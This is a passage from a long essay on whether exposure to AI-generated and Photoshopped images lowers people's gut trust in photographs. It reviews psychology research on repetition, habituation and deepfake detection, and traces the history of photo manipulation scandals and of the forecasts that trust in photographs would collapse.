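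The theory is about people communicating with people, but someone who posts a picture as news is also telling others that something happened. A viewer who gets a photo of a flooded street from their sister believes it without asking whether it is real. If the same photo comes from a stranger selling flood insurance, the stranger's motive may make the viewer examine it more closely.

On this theory, fakes that nobody notices should not weaken the default, however many there are, because nothing triggers doubt. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares it with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, on which people use whatever information they have in a broadly Bayesian way. If that account is right, a belief that fakes are common should affect judgements of every picture, including those with nothing odd about them. Levine and Street say the two theories make many of the same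 predictions about behaviour. The predictions differ for ordinary photos that give no cause for doubt, the kind the adaptation argument is about.

Familiarity from repetition raises trust, but only in the particular picture a person has seen before, as in the experiment by Grinfeld and colleagues. *Illusory implications* describes the usual version with text, in which people see a set of false statements, often in a quiz, and minutes or weeks later rate them as truer than new ones.

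### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Trust in fakes | Trust in real photographs | Must the viewer learn the truth? | Does the change fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | No change, but surprise and emotion weaken | No change, though similar scenes may move the viewer less | No | Partly, after a break |
| Extinction | Falls | Falls | Yes | Yes, with time or a change of setting |
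| Base-rate learning | Falls if the viewer thinks fakes are common | Falls if the viewer thinks fakes are common | No, a believable report is enough | Only when the estimate changes |
| Perceptual learning | Falls for fakes with familiar flaws | Little change | Usually | Slowly, but new generators make it out of date |
| Triggered suspicion | Falls while the suspicion lasts | Falls while the suspicion lasts | No, a rumour is enough | Probably, once the trigger has gone |
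| Familiarity | Rises for a picture seen before | Rises for a picture seen before | No | Can last for weeks |

Only perceptual learning lowers trust in fakes while leaving trust in real photographs roughly unchanged. Extinction, base-rate learning and triggered suspicion lower both, and any of them could explain why most participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* said they leaned towards "AI" when undecided. The table lists the mechanisms separately, but one person can undergo several at once. For example, someone who sees the same fake ten times and then reads a fact-check has become familiar with that picture and also has a reason to doubt the next one.

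### Three viewers

Someone who goes to the cinema every week and prefers films with a lot of digital effects sees thousands of shots a year that look like camera footage of events that never happened, and knows that all of them are invented. If exposure plus knowledge were enough to lower trust in photographs, this person should be among the people who trust photographs least.

The table implies a different result. Habituation should make scenes of collapsing cities less exciting, and perhaps make news footage of a real collapse a little less shocking. But extinction cannot occur, because the viewer never expected the film to show real events. In the equation, V for films and λ are both already 0, so V does not change. Viewers also have no reason to become suspicious, since nobody is trying to deceive them. The lack of a prior expectation is the main reason why fakes presented as fiction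 may teach viewers nothing about news photographs.

A second reason is that people may tie what they learn to the place where they learned it. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, point out that someone who sleeps soundly beside their clock may be kept awake by it in another room. In one experiment they review, participants learned to ignore a distracting flash over a background such as a countryside landscape. The next day, those shown the same landscape could still ignore the flash, but it caught the attention of those shown an industrial one. The evidence in humans is thin and mixed, though. When researchers measured skin responses to a repeated shape, changing the background image or the furniture in the room made no difference. So it is unclear whether even the dulling of emotion carries over from the cinema to the news.

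Films teach people what computers can produce, but this need not make them distrust news pictures, because knowing that a convincing fake is possible is different from thinking that fakes are common. Most people know that banknotes can be forged, for example, and still take their change without checking it.

Unlike the filmgoer, a professional photo retoucher works on pictures that other people take for real. Retouchers alter photographs every day with the original on the screen, so they know exactly what has been changed. Their perceptual learning should be strong, and they may notice a cloned patch of skin or a shadow on the wrong side before other people do. They also know that nearly every picture in certain kinds of magazines has been retouched.

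The retoucher therefore has good reason to doubt a model's complexion, but much less reason to doubt that the model was there. Retouchers work with real scenes whose details have been altered, while the adaptation argument depends on people doubting whether the scene happened at all. Their skill at finding edits may not help with a wholly generated picture either, since it has no edited region. Of the three, the retoucher is the most likely to see some photographs differently at first glance, but probably only the kinds they work on.

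The third person shared the AI-generated picture of Maduro between two soldiers with a family group chat of 30 people. A cousin replied with a fact-check, and several others added laughing faces. Habituation requires repeated exposure, so a single incident can't produce it, and one fake among thousands of pictures should barely change a careful estimate of how common fakes are.

Yet this person may change more than the filmgoer. The embarrassment makes the event striking, so k in the equation is large. At k = 0.5, a single discovery would halve V. Uneventful pictures still have a k of 0.1, so it would take about 30 of them to bring V back to about 0.98. Truth-default theory instead predicts that the incident would turn certain things into triggers for suspicion, perhaps dramatic pictures of breaking news or the account the picture came from. The person would still trust other pictures by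 default, such as a photo of a friend's new kitchen.

The person may also have learned a lesson about sharing. They were punished with laughing faces for posting the picture, and would not have been for privately believing it. They might now check sources before they post, and would probably come across as more sceptical in a survey. But a test of their gut reaction to pictures they aren't thinking of sharing might show no change.

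## Seeing the same image again

Familiarity is the only mechanism in the table above that raises trust, and it does so separately for each picture. Experiments on repetition nearly always test the repeated item, so they give only indirect evidence about how people react to photographs they have never seen.

### Believing a picture and liking it

The illusory truth effect, or truth-by-repetition effect, is the credibility that a claim or image gains from repetition. The mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968, concerns liking instead. Someone may come to enjoy a song after hearing it ten times without believing anything new, and a news photo of a massacre can become more convincing while remaining just as repellent.

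Grinfeld and colleagues found that repetition makes images more credible, which was a new result. Because they measured credibility, their study belongs to the research on truth and repetition, but its publicity links it to the mere-exposure effect, in which repetition increases liking. In Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, Grinfeld says the study is based on that effect, and the article calls it the first demonstration of the effect for images. Taken literally, the claim to be first is wrong, because Zajonc's 1968 experiments already used photographs of faces. The Israeli news agency TPS-IL combined liking and belief, writing that repeated exposure makes people more likely to "perceive it positively or consider it true".

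According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), most truth-by-repetition experiments don't check whether the effect is specific to truth. Their participants might have rated the repeated statements higher on any scale, including liking or importance. This matters for gut trust because a person can grow fond of a picture, such as a film poster, without believing it records a real event.

### Half a century of trivia statements

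Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first experiment on repetition and belief in 1977. As *The truth revisited* recounts, participants rated the validity of trivia statements in successive sessions, with some statements repeated and others new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the new ones did not change.

Later experiments usually have two phases. In *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories*, Béna, Rihet and colleagues (2023) had 299 participants rate how interesting they found 20 statements. Immediately afterwards, participants judged 40 statements, including those 20, as true or false. They called 79% of the repeated trivia statements true, compared with 65% of the new ones. For well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landing, repetition raised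 the figure only from about 19% to about 23%.

The average effect across the field is smaller than Béna and colleagues found for trivia. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for missing small studies with weak or negative results, people rate repeated items as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. The correction is needed because an earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. The effect is 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia but 0.17 for news headlines, which are closer to what people see in a feed.

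*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. Most researchers had assumed that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by reading it twice. The study also compared two models of how people reach these ratings. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on how easily the statement reads only when they find nothing. In the other, the feeling of ease comes first, and people use their knowledge only when they don't rely on that feeling. The second model fitted the answers better. If pictures work the same way, a viewer who knows that a scene never took place could still find it slightly more credible the second time.

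Repetition has less effect on belief in absurd claims. Béna and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single repetition did not increase belief in claims like "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", though a later experiment with more repetitions and a finer rating scale did find an effect.

For decades it was unclear how long the effect lasts, because most comparisons were between separate studies with short and long delays. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the same people for a month. Participants read 64 statements and sorted them into topics such as geography or sport. They then rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and rated different statements in the same way a day, a week and a month later. Across the four tests, with 567 participants analysed, repeated statements averaged 4.51 and new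 ones 4.13. The gap narrowed as the delay grew but was still there after a month. If repetition affects images as it does statements, a fake that circulates for one weekend should gain the most credibility during that weekend.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Perceived truth kept rising with repetition, but with diminishing returns, and the largest increase came with the second encounter.

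People also differ in how much repetition sways them. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) tested 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another, in five sessions over 33 days. They collected 108,600 truth judgements, or 200 per person. Repetition made claims much more believable to some people and had practically no effect on others, and these differences stayed stable from session to session. Nobody showed a stable reversal, in which repetition made claims less believable. If repetition could teach people to distrust what they keep seeing, some stable reversals should have appeared.

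### Repeated photographs and repeated fakes

Grinfeld, De keersmaecker, Arne Roets and Christian Unkelbach published their image study as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect their data. Disappointing results are less likely to go unpublished under this format, which is valuable in a field where nearly every published study supports its hypothesis.

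Participants judged whether each image showed a real object or event. Repetition made images more credible, whether they were genuine or AI-generated. Grinfeld and colleagues found that the effect held across diverse categories and varied little between images, so a few unusual pictures can't explain it.

In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in the criterion for calling repeated images real. If repetition increases belief in genuine and AI-generated images about equally, viewers will call more of both real the second time but be no better at telling them apart.

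Tel Aviv University adds that the effect was stronger among sceptical participants, who generally rated images as less credible. Its article suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possible explanation is that sceptical participants had more room to raise their ratings. Someone who already rates new images at 90 out of 100 can add at most 10 points for a repeated one, while someone who starts at 40 can add up to 60. Either way, low trust in images did not protect these participants from the effect of repetition. A person who had become suspicious of photographs in general might still find a particular fake more credible by the third time it appeared.

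Still, the experiment can't show whether trust in photographs is falling, because it measures only the difference in credibility between repeated and new images, not how credibility has changed over the years. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2022 a viewer gave new images an average credibility of 70 out of 100 and repeated images 75. By 2026, after four years of AI-generated pictures, the same viewer gives them 50 and 55. Trust in pictures has fallen by 20 points, but an experiment like this one would find a repetition effect of 5 points in both years. To test the adaptation argument, researchers would have to vary how many different fakes people had seen beforehand and then compare ratings of pictures that were new to everyone.

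The experiment is also weaker evidence about gut trust than the headlines about it imply, because participants were already thinking about authenticity, as they are in other real-or-fake tests. Research on text gives some reason to think that the effect doesn't depend on slow reflection. In the meta-analysis, it was about as large when participants had five seconds or less to judge a statement (0.42) as when they had unlimited time (0.37). This is limited evidence, though, since five seconds still leaves a good deal of time to think.

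### Why repetition works

Most researchers explain the effect by processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. A repeated statement is easier to read, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the statement is true. This habit is reasonable when most of what people hear is true, but it also makes a repeated lie more believable. A repeated picture might likewise be easier to take in, and so feel more like a record of something real.

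Ease of processing can't fully explain how credible people find videos, though. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed people an educational video about viruses. When the researchers laid a semi-transparent copy of the video over the original, viewers found it harder to process and less credible, as the fluency account predicts. In a later experiment with 365 people, the researchers replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with AI-made versions. Credibility fell again, but viewers did not rate the video as harder to process.

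Fluency may also work by contrast, with a repeated item feeling easier to process next to unfamiliar ones. Nearly all experiments mix the two. For studies that gave one group only repeated items and another group only new ones, the meta-analysis found an effect of 0.17, but this is based on only five estimates, and the margin of error includes zero. If contrast is essential, a fake that everyone keeps seeing would gain trust relative to the other pictures in the feed, but a feed made up entirely of repeats would not raise trust in any of them.

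A second explanation is familiarity. People are more inclined to accept a statement that feels familiar, even when they don't remember where they came across it. This suggests that viewers might be more likely to believe a new fake picture if it resembles one they have already seen. A related explanation is that people remember the content but forget its source, and so attribute it to a more reliable one. A viewer might remember the soldiers gripping Maduro's arms and forget that the picture came from an AI art enthusiast. But Henderson and colleagues point out that if this were right, the effect should grow as memories of the source fade, and in their experiment it shrank.

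According to referential theory, which Unkelbach helped to develop, a statement seems true when the things it mentions already have matching, coherent connections in a person's memory, and repetition strengthens those connections. Applied to Weber's picture, the theory implies that people store the connections between Maduro, soldiers and captivity, so a different picture of the same scene should also seem more credible. Research on text gives this some support, since repeating a statement in different words makes it seem truer by at least as much as repeating it word for word. The theory also implies that contradictory repetitions shouldn't help. Pictures of Maduro in white pyjamas on a cargo plane and in a grey tracksuit on a warship share a subject but contradict each other. A viewer who saw five incompatible versions of the capture might gain little confidence in any of them, which is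 closer to the reaction Hagin described.

Researchers could separate these accounts by showing people a fake and then testing a copy, a similar-looking picture of an unrelated event, and a different picture of the same event. If fluency or familiarity explains the effect, it should appear for the copy and perhaps for the similar-looking picture. If referential theory explains it, it should appear for the copy and the different picture of the same event. Grinfeld and colleagues leave open which mechanism produced their result and whether the same one works for words.

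Photographs can also lend credibility to a claim beside them. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) describe how people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw the claim next to a photo of a bowl of macadamia nuts, even though the photo is no evidence of the nuts' ancestry. Pictures don't always have this effect. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, repetition affected how true the posts seemed, but accompanying pictures did not. In the macadamia example, the photo makes the claim more credible, and the photo's own authenticity is not in question.

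### What weakens the effect

The most reliable remedy is for people to consider whether something is true when they first see it. In the meta-analysis, the effect of repetition was only 0.10 when participants had judged the truth of the statements at first exposure, against 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The protection seems to wear off after about two days. If Mosseri is right that people will start from scepticism, repetition should affect them less, at least for a while. The effect was larger among Grinfeld's sceptics, but they were sceptical in the sense that they gave low ratings, and they may not have asked whether an image was real when they first saw it.

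General warnings do much less. The effect was 0.34 when researchers told participants beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they did not, but this difference could be due to chance after accounting for other features of the studies. The proportion of true statements made no difference either, so repetition increased belief just as much when many of the statements were false. These results make it less likely that a feed full of fakes will by itself stop people from trusting familiar pictures.

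Information about the particular item works better. Across experiments in which people received some sign that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones (−0.18). The wording can matter. Labeling a headline "disputed" had little impact in earlier research, while labeling it "false" eliminated the effect.

No experiment has tested such feedback on repeated still images in quite this way, but there is one on deepfake videos. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two collections, FakeAVCeleb and DFDC, half of them real. After each judgement, the participants learned whether the video was real or fake. They then judged the same videos again. The average rates give the following values for discernment (d′) and response bias (c), with the formulas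 used earlier:

| | FakeAVCeleb, first viewing | FakeAVCeleb, second viewing | DFDC, first viewing | DFDC, second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos called real | 75.6% | 74.8% | 72.5% | 74.9% |
| Fakes called real | 49.0% | 38.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% |
| d′ | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| c | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.19 |

On the second viewing, participants were better at telling real videos from fakes and were less biased towards answering "real", though the bias remained. They became more suspicious of the fakes but not noticeably more suspicious of the real videos. This would be expected if they remembered some of the answers, which Hashmi and colleagues could not rule out because the second round contained no new videos. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much credibility repetition alone would have added.

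Even so, people forgot or disregarded much of the feedback. They judged almost two in five fakes to be real after learning that those same videos were fake. They also misjudged 18% of the videos they had first judged correctly in one collection, and 20% in the other.

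## What happened to trust in photographs after Photoshop

Experiments that last an hour or a month can't show how people's trust in photographs changes over decades. The nearest thing to a long-term test is the history of Photoshop, which went on sale in 1990 and brought convincing photo editing to ordinary computers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seeing is no longer believing* (2005) noted that "Photoshopped" had become a verb. If the adaptation argument is sound, gut trust in photographs should have fallen during those years. Commentators had been announcing or predicting such a fall since long before computers.

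### Exploded notions

In 1897, the New-York Tribune wrote that the saying "photographs do not lie" must join "the growing host of exploded notions", meaning discredited ones, as quoted in PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025). Domus' *Should we really be afraid of deepfakes?* says the article announced that people's faith in photographs had "burst", but the writer was attacking a proverb, partly because portrait studios retouched negatives to flatter vain sitters, and did not report any change in what readers believed. The writer apparently thought most people were still too trusting, since the article describes the methods of faking as "more various and extensive than most persons suspect".

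Fake photographs continued to deceive people. In 1911, shops in Washington began selling tourists souvenir prints that showed them beside President Taft. The next year, the authorities found a similar picture on a man wanted for human trafficking, who had reportedly used it to gain his victims' trust. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge then introduced a bill against "fraudulent or untrue" photographs made without the consent of the person shown. It proposed penalties of up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine, but Congress never passed it. In September 1912, the Tribune printed humorous fakes of the three main presidential candidates riding an elephant, a donkey and a moose.

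### The pyramid and the forecasts

For its February 1982 cover, National Geographic used a computer to move two of the pyramids at Giza closer together so that they would fit the upright format. Few publishers could do this at the time, because the machines cost between $300,000 and $2 million, according to J. D. Lasica's *Photographs that lie* (Washington Journalism Review, 1989). But magazines and newspapers were buying them, and in July 1985 Whole Earth Review ran an article by Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and Jay Kinney that announced the end of photography "as evidence of anything".

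Lasica collected similar warnings from people in photojournalism. George Wedding, the director of photography at the Sacramento Bee, thought that the photograph "as a record of fact" might no longer exist in three or four years. Ken Kobre, who taught photojournalism at San Francisco State, expected digital manipulation to create doubts in viewers' minds more gradually. After Photoshop arrived, Erickson (1994), the editor-in-chief of the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal, wrote that "we'll simply stop believing what we see", and wondered whether it was worth becoming a perpetually suspicious society.

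Fred Ritchin, one of the forecasters, had himself come to doubt photographs in general after learning that one was fake, roughly as the adaptation argument describes. In January 1989 Newsweek printed a picture of the two stars of the film *Rain Man* standing side by side. Ritchin, a former director of photography at the New York Times Magazine, learned about two weeks later that it combined two separate photographs. *Visual Literacy vs. Visual Manipulation* (Messaris, 1994) quotes him as feeling "extraordinarily shaken" and concluding that viewers must now question photographs "at the basic physical level of fact". But a picture editor has more reason than most people to care how Newsweek assembles its pictures, and most readers of that issue may never have learned that the two actors had posed separately.

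Forecasters had predicted that computers would destroy the public's trust in photographs, but Messaris thought they were wrong to assume that the public had always trusted photographs completely. Governments had been altering photographs convincingly for decades. Soviet retouchers, for instance, removed Trotsky from a 1920 photograph of Lenin. The digital edits that alarmed American critics were often trivial by comparison, such as removing a Diet Coke can from a picture of a Pulitzer Prize winner. Messaris also pointed out that scholars had long criticised the public's "naïve realism" about photographs, so they should have welcomed a general loss of trust.

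People could call a photograph fake without giving up on photographs in general, as a dispute from the year before Photoshop went on sale shows. After US fighters shot down two Libyan MiGs in January 1989, the American ambassador to the United Nations produced blurred photographs that, he said, showed missiles under a wing. The Libyan ambassador called them "completely fake". In *Intention and Artifice*, Mitchell (1994) takes this as a sign that the camera's credibility is hard to shake, since the Libyan ambassador treated the pictures as false evidence rather than dismissing them as meaningless. Mitchell nevertheless believed that digital imaging had broken the link between a photograph and its subject, writing that "the referent has come unstuck." His claim is about what photographs can prove, and viewers may be slow to act on it.

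### Scandals, and photographs that still convinced

After 1990 the public heard about photo manipulation mainly through scandals. In 1994 Time altered O.J. Simpson's mug shot for its cover so that he looked more menacing. Newsweek ran the unaltered mug shot on its cover, so anyone could compare the two, and Time's editors apologised a week later.

In 2003 the Los Angeles Times published a picture from Iraq that its photographer Brian Walski had made by merging two shots of the same scene. *Acquiring Knowledge of Digital Video Manipulation Techniques*, a doctoral dissertation (Stavchansky, 2007), describes how the merged picture seems to show a US soldier dealing directly with an Iraqi man carrying a child. The newspaper fired Walski after someone noticed that part of the picture appeared twice. In 2006 Reuters distributed a photograph of a Lebanese skyline in which someone had thickened the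 smoke.

These scandals gave people a reason to doubt news photographs, but people still found them persuasive. In *Can You Believe a Photograph?*, the photography blogger JimK (2004) recalled that many people had declared documentary photography dead when Photoshop appeared. JimK then pointed to the pictures of American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq, which caused an outrage that written reports of the same abuse would not have.

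The example is evidence against a collapse of trust in photographs, but it is weaker evidence about gut trust. The military had already been dealing with the scandal internally for months, so people had good reason to believe the pictures on reflection. And as with Walton's slime, a picture can disturb viewers who don't take it for a record. Still, if people had stopped believing what they saw, it is hard to see why the pictures caused so much more trouble than the words.

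### Showing people how it is done

Some researchers tried to produce the predicted change in the laboratory by showing people how manipulation works and then asking how much they trusted the news. Vernon (1997), in *The credibility of news photography in the digital age*, tested the effects of published examples of digital manipulation, a videotaped demonstration of the techniques, and both together. The groups differed little in how credible they found news photography, but all agreed that its credibility was declining and that digital technology threatened it.

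Vernon's participants may have been unmoved because such information has little effect, or because by 1997 they already knew what computers could do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their shared opinion that news photography was losing credibility also does not show that they trusted photographs less themselves, since a person can hold that opinion and still take a front-page picture as a record of what happened.

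Ten years later, Stavchansky ran a larger experiment on television news, with 68 people in person and 721 online. Students at the University of Texas watched a silent video demonstrating five alterations to moving pictures, including a recoloured necktie, a changed skyline and new text on a poster. They then rated the credibility of television news on a five-point scale, where a higher score meant less credible. A control group rated it without seeing the video.

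The dissertation's abstract reports that people who had learned the techniques found television news less credible. This is true of the averages, but neither main comparison was statistically significant, and Stavchansky's discussion concedes that the video had no overall effect. The dissertation then looks for effects in smaller groups, divided by whether people trusted government officials and by level of study:

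| Group (number of people) | Average after video | Average without video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, everyone (68) | 3.45 | 3.26 | .170 |
| In person, trusted officials (22) | 3.26 | 2.80 | .024 |
| In person, neutral (21) | 3.35 | 3.24 | .639 |
| In person, distrusted officials (25) | 3.68 | 3.68 | .995 |
| Online, everyone (721) | 3.46 | 3.39 | .115 |
| Online, trusted officials (188) | 3.20 | 3.06 | .057 |
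| Online, neutral (224) | 3.30 | 3.30 | .996 |
| Online, distrusted officials (309) | 3.77 | 3.63 | .035 |
| Online, undergraduates (405) | 3.48 | 3.33 | .018 |
| Online, graduate students (316) | 3.44 | 3.46 | .742 |

Three of the eight subgroup results are significant at the usual .05 level, which is more than chance would normally produce, but they don't form a clear pattern. In person, the video affected people who trusted officials but not those who distrusted them. Online, it affected both groups by about the same amount and had no effect on neutral people. It is hard to see why learning about video editing would influence only people with a firm opinion of government officials.

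The main comparisons, which deserve more attention than the subgroups, both point towards less trust. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise online result, gives a difference of about 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.17. The video therefore probably had a small effect or none. By contrast, distrust of officials correlated quite strongly with distrust of television news (r = .54 in person and .43 online). People familiar with editing software rated television news no lower than anyone else did.

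Stavchansky thinks the video may have been too weak. It had no narration and showed neither the software nor a person using it. *Testing priming effects*, an earlier experiment by Fahmy and Wanta, used a narrated demonstration of Photoshop. According to Stavchansky's summary, people who watched it found the news less believable, but people who also read a printed explanation found it more believable. Fahmy and Wanta suggest that the combination may have turned people against the message. If awareness makes people suspicious, adding a printed explanation should not reverse the effect, so the experiment is weak support for the adaptation argument at best.

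A study from 1992 fits the argument better, though it concerned staged television scenes, not edited photographs. As Messaris describes it, Slattery and Tiedge labelled some news segments as staged. Labelling a segment did not change how credible viewers found it, but credibility ratings fell when more than one story in a programme carried a label. Repeated discoveries of staging may therefore reduce credibility even when a single discovery does not. All these experiments relied on considered ratings given soon after the lesson, and none measured a first impression.

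### Six fakes and 3,476 people

By the late 2010s people had lived with Photoshop for a generation, and researchers could study how they judged fakes in online posts, where they now saw them. For *Fake images*, Shen, Kasra and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,476 people aged 20 to 87 through an online platform for paid tasks. Each person saw a mock-up of a post containing one of six fake images and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The images included a bridge collapse, a war scene and an animal with a cat's head and a mouse's body. The researchers varied the post's supposed source, from the New York Times to an unknown Twitter user, and how many people had apparently shared or liked it.

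Most people gave the images fairly low credibility ratings. Internet skills, photo-editing experience and social media use predicted the ratings, while the source and the number of shares hardly mattered. UC Davis' announcement, *Fake or Real?*, presented the low ratings as good news that consumers are wary and less gullible than one might presume. Nieman Lab's *A new study provides some dispiriting evidence* (2018) called it discouraging that people paid so little attention to where a picture came from.

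The ratings don't establish that people could tell fake from real, because every image was fake. A viewer who gave all pictures on the internet a 2 would have looked just as perceptive as one who spotted the flaws. The experiment measured the false-alarm rate but not the hit rate, so it can't separate discernment from response bias. Shen, Kasra and O'Brien later wrote of people's "general inability to detect manipulated images on their own", which is hard to reconcile with the university's cheerful account.

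The low ratings can't be compared with earlier ones because nobody ran the same experiment in 1985, and people would have doubted a cat-headed mouse then too. If the ratings came from general suspicion, they would be some of the best evidence that considered belief adapted after Photoshop.

### Trust in pictures and trust in the press

No survey seems to have asked the public the same question about news photographs every few years from 1980 onwards. Researchers instead have evidence about confidence in the media as a whole, which fell steeply during the 1990s. Fahmy, Fosdick and Johnson (2005), in *A Survey of Magazine Professionals' Practices and Attitudes*, include editing software such as Photoshop among the many causes of that fall.

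Photoshop may have reduced trust in photographs, but the timing alone can't show it. People who think reporters are biased will trust a newspaper's photographs less even if they have never heard of Photoshop, because they don't trust the editor who chose them. Larry Gross, a communication professor interviewed by The Christian Science Monitor in 2005, mentioned both growing awareness of photo editing and growing suspicion of institutions in general. Stavchansky's correlations also suggest that people's views of television news are closely related to their views of authority. To isolate the effect of Photoshop, researchers would need surveys showing that trust in news photographs fell faster than trust in written news from the same outlets.

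Some writers nevertheless treat the change in viewers as obvious. Flashbak's *Believing Is Seeing* states that digital tools brought a "loss of faith" in photography, and that viewers have become "increasingly savvy, even habitually skeptical". That may describe how people talk about photographs, but the piece offers no measurement of how they react to them.

### Why no collapse came

The evidence is consistent with a modest fall in trust after Photoshop, but not with the collapse that Wedding and Erickson expected. Westling's explanation is that people became aware of the technology and learned to rely on other indicators, such as the source. Shen and colleagues found mixed support for this. Participants with more photo-editing experience judged fakes differently, but participants found a picture no more credible when it was attributed to the New York Times than when it was attributed to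 a stranger on Twitter. They may have ignored the source labels because they knew the posts were part of a study. People may also check sources less often than they say they do.

A simpler explanation is that most photographs still showed things that had happened. Messaris cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that by 1989 computers had altered ten percent of the colour photographs published in the United States. But the alterations were often like those of the Orange County Register, which gave its outdoor pictures of the 1984 Olympics a smog-free blue sky. A reader who heard about the sky still had no reason to doubt that the athletes had run. Most readers did not hear about such changes. Kelly (2008), looking back on the period of the 1985 article in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, called the alterations "stealth jobs" that nobody admitted to. In the extinction model, an alteration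 that a viewer never discovers supports trust just as a real photograph does.

JimK argued that the pictures of prisoner abuse were believable partly because they came from many sources and spread so quickly that large-scale manipulation was very unlikely.

Newsrooms also defended their pictures. *I believe in faking* (2017), a history of early photojournalism, traces this habit back more than a century and argues that debates over manipulation helped define photojournalism as a profession. In the digital period, the Asbury Park Press, a New Jersey newspaper, banned electronic tampering with news photos after an editor removed a man from one and filled the gap with a copy of the wall beside him. In *A Stanford university CS 201 Project*, Vallaeys (1998) quotes a "viewfinder test" from a journal article: an editorial photograph should contain no more and no less than the photographer saw through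 the viewfinder. Walski's composite fails this test because the soldier and the man with the child never stood that way at the same moment.

Gross described swift dismissals like Walski's as "show trials" that could shore up public confidence. They could also damage it, because readers learn from each one that a respected newspaper has printed a fake. Messaris worried that public promises not to alter photographs would make readers too confident. The photographer could have kept the Diet Coke can out of the picture, for example, by standing somewhere else, and no rule against editing would have applied.

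Magazines were looser than newsrooms about altering photographs. Fewer than four in ten of the 210 magazine editors who answered a 2003 survey by Fahmy, Fosdick and Johnson would alter or enhance an image to improve its readability, but few supported a proposal to put special marks, like quotation marks, around undoctored photographs. In 2007 Redbook retouched its cover photograph of the singer Faith Hill to make her look thinner, and its editor defended the retouching as standard industry practice. If newsroom discipline protected trust, trust should have held up much better for news photographs than for magazine covers.

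The remaining possibility is that awareness changes what people say about photographs but leaves their gut trust mostly unchanged. Vernon's results fit this, since everyone agreed that credibility was falling, yet the demonstrations made little difference. So does the psychologist Nash's observation that doctored photographs can shape what people believe and remember about public events. But the results fit the other explanations equally well, because nobody took the quick, indirect measurements that could have shown a change in first impressions.

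In an earlier study, summarised in their 2005 paper, Fahmy and Fosdick imagined a reader whose gut trust had fallen. The reader sees an extraordinary photograph, assumes it is fake, checks the caption for the words "photo illustration", and only then looks again with appreciation. Fahmy and Fosdick had no data on how many readers do this.

These explanations can all be true. The most important is probably that most photographs remained reliable, because this would have kept trust high whether or not knowing that photographs can be faked affects gut trust.

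### From Photoshop to AI images

Two of the explanations depend on conditions that AI image generators are changing. When Lasica was writing, the cheap way to alter a photograph was to run new software on an $8,000 personal computer. Photoshop became affordable, but a convincing composite still took practice, and even Walski, with 25 years of experience, left a visible duplication. People can now make a lifelike scene without that skill. Fakes could therefore become a much larger share of the pictures people see, and people would be less reassured that most photographs are true. How far trust fell would still depend on how many fakes people discovered.

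Newsrooms can also discipline fewer of the people who make fakes. The Los Angeles Times could fire Walski, but Ian Weber, who made the picture of Maduro between two soldiers, had no picture editor supervising him. News organisations can still guarantee their own photographs, and that guarantee might become more valuable as other pictures become less reliable. But it would help only viewers who pay attention to the source, and most participants in the experiment by Shen and colleagues did not seem to.

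The content of the fakes also matters. The best-known scandals of the Photoshop years involved altered photographs of real scenes, such as the pyramids at Giza, Simpson's mug shot, and smoke over the Lebanese city. Someone who remembered these cases could conclude that editors exaggerate and still believe that the events happened. Wholly invented scenes were already possible before AI generators. Lehmuskallio, Häkkinen and Seppänen, in *Photorealistic computer-generated images are difficult to distinguish from digital photographs*, found that 20 professional photographers and photo editors could not tell the two apart by looking at them on a screen. But AI has made inventing a scene as easy as altering one, and someone who discovers an invented scene learns that the event itself may not have happened. This is closer to the lesson that the adaptation argument needs, so AI images could lower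 gut trust even if Photoshop did not.

The lack of an original is not an entirely new problem. In 1989 Nancy Tobin, art director of the Asbury Park Press, worried that digital cameras would leave "no original print" to check a picture against.

Stavchansky suggests that people are easiest to fool while a technique is new, and become harder to fool as knowledge of it spreads. On this view, the public caught up with Photoshop because its basic operations, such as copying, pasting and smoothing, stayed much the same for years. People may not have time to catch up with image generators, because the flaws they learn to spot keep disappearing. Stavchansky proposes the idea as a subject for research and gives no evidence that trust has risen and fallen in this way.

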